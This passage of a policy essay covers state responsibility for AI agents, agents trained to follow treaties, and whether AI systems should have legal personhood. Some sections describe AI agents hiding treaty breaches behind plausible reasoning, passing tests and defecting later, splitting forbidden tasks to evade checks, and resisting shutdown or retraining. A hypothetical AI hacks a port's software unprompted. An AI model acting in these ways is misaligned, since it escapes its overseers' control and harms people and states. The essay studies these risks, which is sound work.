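If a private electricity trader runs the agent for its own profit, its conduct isn't A's unless A adopts it, as Iran's government did after students occupied the American embassy in 1979. But A still owes B due diligence, the duty to take reasonable steps to stop people from using its territory to harm other states. In 1949, the International Court of Justice found Albania responsible because it must have known about mines in its waters and had not warned the British ships that hit them. Some lawyers doubt that this duty covers harm done through computers. *Treaty-Following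 AI* quotes the legal scholar Talita Dias, who finds that most states that have taken a position think it does.

### When nobody intended the harm

In the electricity trader's case, B may have no claim under international law. If A had sensible safety rules, the trader followed them, and no official could have foreseen the intrusion, then A has met its duty of due diligence. The trader has no duties to B under international law, and neither does the agent, which is legally an object. The people who lost power could still sue the trader in a national court, if they can identify it and the law of its country requires it to pay. The Hugging Face breach, which no government seems to have ordered, raises much the same problem.

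This differs from the gap in criminal law that Human Rights Watch (2016) warned about in the talks on autonomous weapons. A commander who uses such a weapon to commit a war crime can go to prison. But if the weapon unexpectedly attacks civilians, there may be nobody to convict, since the commander did not intend the attack and a court can't punish a machine. The commander's state may still owe compensation, because attributing the attack to the state doesn't require intent. The trader's agent can leave a gap in state responsibility as well as in punishment.

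States have closed a similar gap for spacecraft. Under a 1972 treaty, a state that launches a space object must pay for damage the object does on the ground, even if the state was not at fault. The rule also covers private launches from its territory. After a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris across northern Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid C$3 million.

*Treaty-Following AI* predicts that a general AI treaty of this kind would take too long, and suggests that parties to a particular agreement could instead accept responsibility for any AI agent operating from their territory. This would solve B's problem and give A a strong reason to regulate its companies. However, countries with many data centres, above all the United States, would bear most of the burden, so they would probably ask for something in return.

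### Agents that refuse to break a treaty

Rules on responsibility mostly help after damage is done. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes to prevent treaty breaches by building AI agents that obey their government unless an instruction, or their own plan for carrying it out, would violate a particular treaty. The proposal extends an earlier one for agents that obey national law. It covers agents that governments use for any kind of work, from logistics to intelligence.

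A and B might, for instance, sign a treaty against attacking each other's power networks. Before A's agent accepted a task or took a step that might matter, it would reason roughly as follows:

1. It checks whether the goal or the planned step raises an issue under the treaty.
2. It finds the relevant provision and works out what it could plausibly mean.
3. If the text is unclear, it consults other sources that the treaty allows, such as a tribunal's rulings, and ranks the possible readings.
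4. It estimates the chance that the step would be a breach and compares this with the level of legal risk the parties have agreed to accept.
5. If the risk is too high, it refuses and looks for a lawful way to do the job.

A full legal analysis of every step would be slow and expensive, so the agent could rely on quick judgement for routine work, as people do, and reuse earlier analyses of similar cases. It would also have to accept only a very low risk of a breach at each step, because an agent that took 10,000 doubtful steps a year, each with a 1% chance of being a breach, would commit about 100 breaches.

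### How the agents would know what the treaty means

The simplest method is to have AI agents interpret treaties using the ordinary rules in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. An interpreter starts with the ordinary meaning of the words, in their context and in light of the treaty's purpose, and takes account of what the parties have since agreed and done. If the meaning is still unclear, the interpreter can look at records of the negotiations. None of these rules requires the interpreter to be human. The agent's reading would guide its own behaviour but would not bind anyone else.

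If AI agents learn from the internet how states apply a treaty, a government that wanted to cheat could flood the internet with false examples. *Treaty-Following AI* cites studies of the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites that published up to 10,000 articles a day, apparently to influence AI models. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated the network's false stories at least a third of the time.

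The parties could avoid much of this by writing special rules. They could define terms such as "self-replication" in the treaty, give agents an official archive and forbid them to rely on other sources. Agents can read very long documents, so the treaty could cover individual military bases or undersea cables. The parties could also set up a tribunal of human judges whose rulings every agent had to follow. It could decide hypothetical cases before an agent met a real one.

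A tribunal is probably essential. Many clauses have more than one defensible reading, and government lawyers usually prefer the one that suits their government. Each side's agents would do the same unless somebody neutral settled the question. The drawback is that governments would have to accept rulings they disliked.

### Why this could help states trust each other

If a government ordered its officials to break a treaty, some would refuse, others might talk to a journalist, and many would worry about sanctions or future prosecution. An AI agent that obeyed its government regardless of the law would do none of these things. *Treaty-Following AI* cites experiments in which people behaved more dishonestly when they could delegate a task to AI, and in which machines carried out requests to cheat far more often than human agents did.

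Such an agent might also break a treaty without orders because it judged that doing so would help its government. The other side could not easily tell an ordered breach from an accidental one, so even an honest government would struggle to show that it was keeping its word. If country B knew that country A's agents would refuse to attack B's power network, B would have less reason to fear a surprise attack or to plant malicious software in A's network as a precaution.

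The method would also work with a political declaration, so two governments whose legislatures would not approve a treaty could still train their AI agents on a joint statement.

*Treaty-Following AI* also hopes for nearly irrevocable promises to share the benefits of AI, which agents would carry out automatically. That seems too optimistic, because the richer state would still own the computers and could switch the agents off.

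### Why the agents need no legal personality

The agent does not have to be a legal person for this to work. The treaty binds the states, and the agent treats the treaty's text as a limit on what it may do, much as today's models follow the written guidelines their developers train them on. The agent can do this without respecting the law or fearing punishment.

An AI agent could still look for a loophole by reasoning that the ban doesn't apply to it because treaties bind only states. The parties can prevent this by stating in the treaty which agents it covers and that each party is responsible for what its agents do.

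*Treaty-Following AI* argues that giving AI agents international legal personality would make it even harder to hold states responsible for them, because it would separate the agents from the government that uses them. That government could then blame an agent for harm such as a power cut. Personality under the state's national law would do less harm, and a public register of agents could make them easier to trace, but state responsibility depends on the agent's relationship with the state, not on its status under national law.

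### Bad interpretations, hidden agents and outsiders

The evidence on AI models' legal skill is mixed but dated. AI-written arguments earned average to superior scores in the 2025 Jessup competition, a leading mock trial in international law, although judges found their legal analysis weaker than their organisation. The legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis found that models could describe the correct method for identifying a rule of customary law and still fail to apply it. Models have improved considerably since then, so competence is probably no longer the main obstacle.

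Honesty is a bigger problem, and it could get worse as models become more skilled. A model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer, and models tend to tell users what they want to hear. An agent might therefore produce a convincing excuse for what its government wanted, with a flaw that human reviewers might miss. An agent could also pass every test and break the treaty later.

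B would also have to check that A was using the agents it had promised. A could retrain them, run different ones in a hidden data centre or ask a friendly company to do the forbidden work. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests connecting every agent to a certified server that would audit a random sample of its legal judgements. Any defence ministry would be reluctant to let a system that its rival trusted inspect its secret operations. The proposal might reduce the need to monitor officials' orders, but B would still need access to A's networks to know which model was running. A would have to prove this again for each new model.

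Dividing the work among several agents is another way around the treaty. One could map B's power network, another write the intrusion software, and a third deliver it. Each might conclude that its own part was lawful. Preventing this would require at least one agent to have access to the whole plan and the power to stop it.

States that don't join could use agents without these limits. A and B might then be unwilling to restrict their own agents, particularly in war, where an agent's refusal at the wrong moment could lead to deaths. The idea therefore suits promises the parties would want to keep whatever outsiders do, and promises that concern only how the parties treat each other.

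Private companies cannot join a treaty between states. Governments would have to pass laws requiring companies' AI agents to follow it, and anyone who downloaded a model could try to train it to ignore the treaty. *Treaty-Following AI* mostly leaves companies' agents for later work. This is a serious omission, because a treaty that covered only government agents would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach.

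## Whether an agreement should give AI systems legal status

An AI agent can follow a treaty without being a legal person, but some people want to make AI systems legal persons for other reasons. They may want victims to be able to sue an agent that causes harm, or they may think that AI systems could suffer. An agreement on advanced AI could forbid legal personhood for AI systems, allow it under conditions or leave the decision to each country.

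People use the word "personhood" for three quite different proposals:

- **A narrow status** would let an AI system own property, make contracts, sue and be sued, as a company can.
- **Welfare protection** would limit what people may do to an AI system, much as cruelty laws protect dogs. It need not let the system do anything in its own name.
- **Political rights** would include voting and free speech.

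A government can give AI systems legal powers without deciding that they deserve moral concern, or the reverse. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026) points out that companies can sue although nobody thinks they have feelings, while animals may deserve moral concern but can't sign a contract.

### Property and contracts as a reason to cooperate

The best-known argument for giving AI systems a narrow legal status comes from Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) summarises their view that advanced AI systems should perhaps have the right to own property and make contracts so that the law can hold them accountable. They also think these rights could make conflict between people and AI systems less likely.

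One argument for giving AI systems legal status starts with a capable system whose goals differ from those of its developers. Today the developers can retrain it or shut it down at any time, and it can't keep anything it earns, so resisting may be its best option. People can foresee this, which gives them a reason to act against the system first.

An example with invented numbers shows how trade could help. Suppose peace is worth 2 to each side, a successful surprise attack is worth 4, and the side that gets attacked receives 0. If both attack, each gets 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma like the one in Gan's model, so both sides attack. Now suppose the two sides can make contracts worth 1 to each, and an attack would end all future contracts. Three contracts would raise the value of peace to 5, so neither side would want to attack a peaceful partner, although each would still attack if it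 expected the other to.

Salib and Goldstein prefer contracts with an AI system to a promise not to switch it off, because both sides gain from a contract, whereas people gain nothing by keeping the promise. This argument depends on the AI system needing something from people. If each contract were worth only 0.1 to the system, it would have to expect more than 20 contracts for peace to be the better choice. A superintelligence that could make everything it needed might not expect any. Courts would also have to enforce an AI system's contracts against the company that owned its servers, or the system's property would be worthless.

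The other argument for a narrow status is that victims sometimes have nobody to sue. Brensing cites two such cases described by researchers at Google DeepMind. An "escaped" AI system acts beyond its owner's control, and an "orphan" system's owner has disappeared. If the system held money in its own name, a court could at least seize that money.

Chesterman replies that making an AI system pay is a formality if it owns nothing. He would rather make code traceable, impose strict duties of oversight and require companies to set money aside for possible harm. This seems to solve most of the problem better, because a victim can collect from an insurer without anyone deciding whether the software is a person. Even AI Frontiers, which opposes bans on personhood, says today's language models probably shouldn't have it.

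### Protecting an AI system's own welfare

Supporters of welfare protection worry that a company could mistreat millions of copies of a conscious model before anyone noticed. Experts such as Jeff Sebo and Robert Long believe that AI systems might be conscious or become so. The Sentience Institute, a research group, argues that legal rights improved the lives of people who had previously lacked them, and expects them to do the same for other sentient beings.

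Katherine Forrest, a former US federal judge, imagines an AI system that convinces a court that it can think and is unhappy. She asks whether people would tell it, "Too bad, you are effectively chattel" (quoted in Ehrett, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*).

Pope Leo XIV told AI experts at the Vatican on 30 October 2026 that AI systems have no experiences or bodies and "do not feel joy or pain", according to Arab News' *Pope warns AI agents are ‘tools, not persons’*. He may be right, but scientists still disagree about whether AI consciousness is possible. Public feeling won't settle the question either. *Should AIs be people too?* (Brakel, 2026) reports that more than a hundred people attended a funeral for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, which is good evidence that people get attached to chatbots but almost no evidence that chatbots suffer.

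New York courts faced a similar question when lawyers asked them to release two chimpanzees, Kiko and Tommy, on the ground that they were legal persons. An appeals court refused, reasoning that chimpanzees can't bear legal duties. An AI system might meet that test better than a chimpanzee, since it can read a contract and carry it out, but most people would be far more confident that the chimpanzee feels pain. The ability to bear duties is therefore a better test for granting a narrow legal status than for deciding whose welfare to protect.

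A legislature could forbid cruelty to AI systems without making them legal persons. In an international agreement, though, even this protection could interfere with enforcement, because a developer ordered by inspectors to delete a forbidden model might argue that deleting it was cruel. Any welfare clause would have to specify which rule takes priority.

### Votes, free speech and copies

The United Foundation for AI Rights (UFAIR), a campaign group, compares bans on AI personhood to the laws that once denied women the vote. Its supporters think lawmakers are again excluding a group because doing so seems natural to them. AI Frontiers raises the more practical possibility that voting might teach AI agents human norms of civic duty.

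The ease of copying AI systems is a very strong objection to giving them rights such as the vote. If a company ran a million copies of a model in a country with ten million human voters, and each copy had a vote, the company's model would hold about 9% of all votes. A woman who gained the vote in 1920 could not multiply it by copying herself. Brakel, who works at the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that opposes AI personhood, similarly argues that AI systems with free speech rights could flood public debate at almost no cost and go to court to challenge even a rule requiring them to label their posts.

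AI Frontiers replies that the danger depends on which rights a government grants, so a ban on AI voting would deal with it better than a ban on all legal status. That is right about voting, but speech is harder because companies can claim free speech rights for their products. After a teenager's suicide, the parents sued the chatbot company Character.AI, and its lawyers argued that the US Constitution protects "speech, not just human speakers". If courts accepted that argument, chatbots would gain much of the benefit of free speech without any legislature voting on personhood.

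### Objects, companies or natural persons

Alexander and colleagues ask which legal category would keep the law most coherent in the long run, meaning that its rules make sense together and don't contradict each other. They compare three:

| Category | What an advanced AI system would have | Their assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Object | No rights, and people answer for what it does | Adequate for the systems of 2025, but perhaps untenable for very humanlike ones |
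| Fictional person, like a company | Rights the state can limit, such as making contracts, with people able to sue on its behalf | Solves some problems, creates others and wouldn't last |
| Non-fictional person, like a human being | Rights the state can't take away, such as life, due process and freedom from slavery | Tentatively the best for at least some advanced systems |

The law creates fictional persons and can abolish them, but it merely recognises non-fictional persons, who exist even without official registration. Alexander and colleagues expect problems with classifying AI systems as objects when people try to marry their companion robots, leave them money or set them free, because the law allows none of these with an object. Countries would handle such cases differently, so their laws would conflict. Alexander and colleagues also think that mixing the categories would probably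 fail.

Legal coherence matters, but it is an odd first priority in deciding whether to give AI systems legal status, because a coherent legal order could still make a dangerous system impossible to stop. A system with a right to life could challenge an order to delete it, and a company could not own one that had a right to freedom from slavery. If AI systems were legal persons, an agreement that capped training runs would also limit how many persons could come into existence, and inspections would require lawyers for the models as well as for the states.

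Counting the persons would also be hard. Alexander and colleagues would recognise only systems that are suitably individuated, meaning that someone can tell them apart. They use the United Nations' definition of legal identity, under which a person's legal identity begins with birth registration and ends with a death certificate. It isn't obvious when a model dies if its developer has a backup, or whether 10,000 running copies are one person or 10,000.

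### Objections to a narrow status

Even a status limited to property and contracts worries many people. Brakel fears that a company would set up an AI entity to take risks the company would not take itself, then let the entity fail when things went wrong. Defenders can fairly reply that companies already do this with subsidiaries, and that courts sometimes make the owners pay when they have used a company for fraud. But Chesterman observes that the law already struggles with limited liability, and AI would make the practice easier. An agent could register a thousand companies overnight, each with a few hundred dollars, and a victim might never find whoever has the money.

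The historian Yuval Noah Harari worries more about control. He warns that AI-run companies could own assets, hire people and sue in court, which would give AI systems access to all of finance, the economy and politics, according to Letra P's *Javier Milei, las sociedades sin humanos y los peligros*. AI Frontiers accepts the danger but notes that a sufficiently powerful AI system might get rich without legal status, for instance by paying people to hold property for it. A court can freeze a registered company's bank account more easily than it can find those people. But the company could also hire excellent lawyers to get the account unfrozen, so legal status would help both the authorities and the AI system.

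Harari also objects that the threat of prison can't frighten an AI system. Brakel similarly doubts that taking its money would work like a fine, or that threatening to switch it off would deter it. AI Frontiers answers that punishment doesn't require fear. An agent with goals needs money and computing power to pursue them, so a judge could hinder it by cutting off either. This might work on an agent that plans far ahead and cares about its future resources, but it would do little to one that only wants to finish its current task. AI Frontiers concedes that nobody knows how legal incentives would affect AI behaviour overall.

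In his speech, Pope Leo objected to legal personhood for AI systems on practical as well as religious grounds, saying it could leave victims "to confront a faceless entity". Governments could meet the practical objection by requiring a named human to answer for each system, though this wouldn't change his view that machines are "tools, not persons".

### What governments have done

Four American states have banned legal personhood for AI systems. Idaho was first, in 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Its law also covers animals and inanimate objects, and was mainly a reaction against environmental and animal rights campaigns. North Dakota followed in 2023, Utah in 2024, and Tennessee more recently. According to AI Frontiers, legislators in 12 states have introduced such bills.

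These laws change little for now, because AI systems already had no legal rights. They mainly stop judges from recognising AI personhood in future cases. More recent bills in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin would go further by declaring that AI systems are not conscious and barring them from marrying, owning property or running companies. Lawmakers can reasonably decide who may own property, but whether an AI system is conscious is a factual question that a vote can't settle.

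The bans probably reflect public opinion. In a June 2026 poll of registered American voters, 77% said AI should always be a tool that humans control, and 11% said advanced systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood. Noble Predictive Insights conducted the poll for The Center Square, a US news service, and Brakel cites it in his case against personhood. The margin is too large for the wording to explain. But the question asked about rights and personhood together, so the result doesn't show what voters think of a narrow status that would help victims collect damages.

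Argentina has moved in the other direction. President Javier Milei sent the Senate a company-law bill in May 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026), and promoted it in the Financial Times as a way to create "non-human corporations". Milei argues that legal personality would let the government tax, supervise and punish AI-run companies, and even close them, according to tportal's *Tvrtke bez direktora, zaposlenika i vlasnika?*

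The bill is less radical than Milei's phrase suggests. iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados operadas por inteligencia artificial* explains that the company would be the legal person and the AI system running it would remain an object. Article 14 defines an automated company as one that needs no employees or other human staff for its ordinary operations. Such a company would have to include the word "Automatizada" in its name and use its own assets to pay for any damage its AI systems caused, according to El Cronista's *El proyecto de Sturzenegger que Bullrich busca destrabar*.

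Accounts differ on how much human involvement the bill's original text required. CNA's *Argentina's plan for AI-run companies can't avoid humans* reported in July that each automated company would need a human administrator to oversee it. But researchers at the University of Buenos Aires, cited by iProfesional, read the bill as allowing boards of AI agents. They also warned that the people responsible may supervise less if they are too far removed from the consequences.

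Other senators had similar doubts. In August Patricia Bullrich, who leads Milei's party in the Senate, promised changes that would make identifiable people responsible for automated companies. C5N's *Distintas ONGs piden frenar las sociedades automatizadas* reports that more than 30 campaign groups still asked her to delete the article. Ámbito's *El Gobierno avanzó con varias de las modificaciones que propuso en junio* reports that the companies regulator has meanwhile introduced other parts of the reform on its own, such as letting founders contribute cryptocurrency as capital.

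In early December the bill was still in the Senate. Congress is in special session until 31 December, but it may take up only the subjects on a set list, according to Infobae's *El Gobierno publicó el decreto de la convocatoria a extraordinarias* (2026). The eleven subjects listed in El Día's *Sesiones extraordinarias en diciembre* do not include company law, so the bill is very unlikely to pass before 2027.

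### Four clauses and one damaged port

Neither the MIRI draft nor the treaty that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* appears to include a clause on the legal status of AI systems. The closest provision is UNESCO's voluntary recommendation against giving them legal personality. Negotiators would therefore have to write their own clause.

Suppose country X allows AI systems to become legal persons, and one of them owns and runs a freight company there. The company has $2 million in the bank and no human owner. It ships goods through a port in country Y. To get the company's containers moved first, the AI system breaks into the port's booking software and crashes it, though nobody told it to. The port loses $40 million.

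| Clause | What it would provide | What the port could collect |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | No party may make an AI system a legal person or recognise one made elsewhere | The $2 million, if a court can seize it, and anything the port wins from the developer |
| Silence | Nothing | The $2 million and anything the port wins from the developer |
| Limited status | An AI system may own property and make contracts if a registered human guarantor with $25 million of insurance answers for it | $27 million, and whatever the guarantor can pay |
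| Review | A ban until the parties agree that certain evidence exists | The same as under the ban |

### A ban

If X had signed the agreement, granting the AI system legal personhood would have breached it. Y could prove the breach without sending inspectors, because a state has to publish its company law and keep a register if it wants other countries to deal with its companies. This makes a ban on personhood far easier to verify than a compute cap. If X had not signed, it could grant personhood, but Y's courts would still have to treat the AI system as an object.

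The port could not then sue the AI system in Y, so the court might have to proceed against the money itself, as an American court did with the 422 casks of wine. The clause should therefore stop AI systems from claiming rights in court without stopping their victims from reaching the assets.

A ban also has a large loophole. Argentina's automated companies would not breach it, because the company is the legal person and the AI system only runs it. AI Frontiers finds the same gap in the four American laws, which don't address whether a non-person can run a company. To close it, negotiators would have to require every company to have at least one human who controls it and is responsible for it.

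Opponents of bans on AI legal status worry about locking in a decision that people may later regret. Their case is stronger against a treaty than against a state law. Idaho can repeal its ban on its own, but a party to a treaty would have to withdraw or get other governments to agree to a change.

### Silence

If the agreement didn't mention legal status, each country's ordinary law would apply. If Chesterman is right about recognition between states, Y's courts would let the port sue. It would win easily and collect $2 million of its $40 million. It could try to recover the rest from the system's developer, but only if Y's law allowed this and the port could find the developer. X would probably owe nothing unless it had failed to take reasonable care.

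Leaving legal status out of the agreement would also encourage countries to compete for AI-run companies by setting few requirements for them. A spokesperson for Milei's office told CNA that the government wants to make Argentina "an attractive jurisdiction" for automated companies. Countries have competed for ship registrations in this way for decades. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands register over 40% of the world's merchant tonnage, most of which belongs to owners elsewhere.

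The agreement itself could also become harder to enforce. Many investment treaties let foreign companies claim compensation when a government takes their property. If Y enforced the compute cap by closing a data centre owned by an AI-run company from X, the company might claim compensation from Y. A human-run company could do the same, so negotiators should rule out such claims for both kinds of company.

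Still, leaving personhood out of an agreement would avoid a dispute that could delay it. People on both sides feel strongly, and some sponsors of the American bans on AI personhood base them on the belief that God made only humans in his image. If a clause on personhood would delay a compute cap by a year, negotiators should probably leave it out.

### A limited status with a human guarantor

Brensing proposes a structure that could serve as a model, in which an AI system would run an operating company with a stated purpose, inside a holding company that people control. The holding company would bear the final liability, and people could reverse the arrangement if it went badly. A pilot with EU limited companies is in preparation. Bullrich's promised changes would bring the Argentine bill closer to this structure, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without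 humans*, reports that the bill already required a human promoter with unlimited liability.

Even with unlimited liability, a guarantor can't pay more than they own. If X's freight company had paid a student with $5,000 in savings to sign the form, the port could collect only $5,000 more. The insurance matters much more, because it would pay $25 million and give insurers a reason to charge reckless companies more or refuse to cover them. Insurers would have little data at first, so early premiums might be largely guesswork.

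A 1992 treaty on oil spills offers a good precedent. Tankers that carry more than 2,000 tonnes of oil as cargo must have insurance, and victims can claim directly from the insurer. The parties also require a certificate of insurance from ships that enter their ports, even if the ship's own country never joined. A country that joined an AI agreement could similarly tell its banks and ports not to deal with any AI-run company that lacked a certificate. This would protect its ports even if the company's home country had not signed the agreement.

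However, this clause gives up most of what Salib and Goldstein hope to gain. If the people in charge can dissolve the company at any time, the AI system has no secure property and little more reason to cooperate than before. If they can't dissolve it, the guarantor is responsible for something no human controls. States could adopt the clause to protect victims, but it is unlikely to make a hostile AI system cooperate.

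### A review clause

A review clause would ban personhood for a fixed period, perhaps five years, and ask a scientific panel to report before the parties decided whether to continue the ban. If X went ahead during that period, the port would be in the same position as under a permanent ban. A joint decision at the end would also reduce the conflicts between national laws that worry Alexander and colleagues, because the rule would change for all parties on the same day.

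The hard part is choosing the evidence. For a narrow status, the panel could study whether penalties work. AI Frontiers suggests small trials. Researchers could, for example, give some agents a budget that they lose when they break a rule, then compare them with agents that have nothing to lose. A model that recognised the trial might behave well only until it ended. The panel would also have to judge whether investigators can reliably tell which copy of a system took a given action.

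None of this evidence would show whether an AI system can suffer. No accepted test for that exists, and a developer can train a model to say that it is or isn't conscious. A review that made property rights depend on proof of consciousness might never end, and companies can already own property without such proof. The parties would do better to set separate conditions for a narrow legal status and for welfare protection, and to leave votes out of the review until somebody has a convincing answer to the problem of copies.
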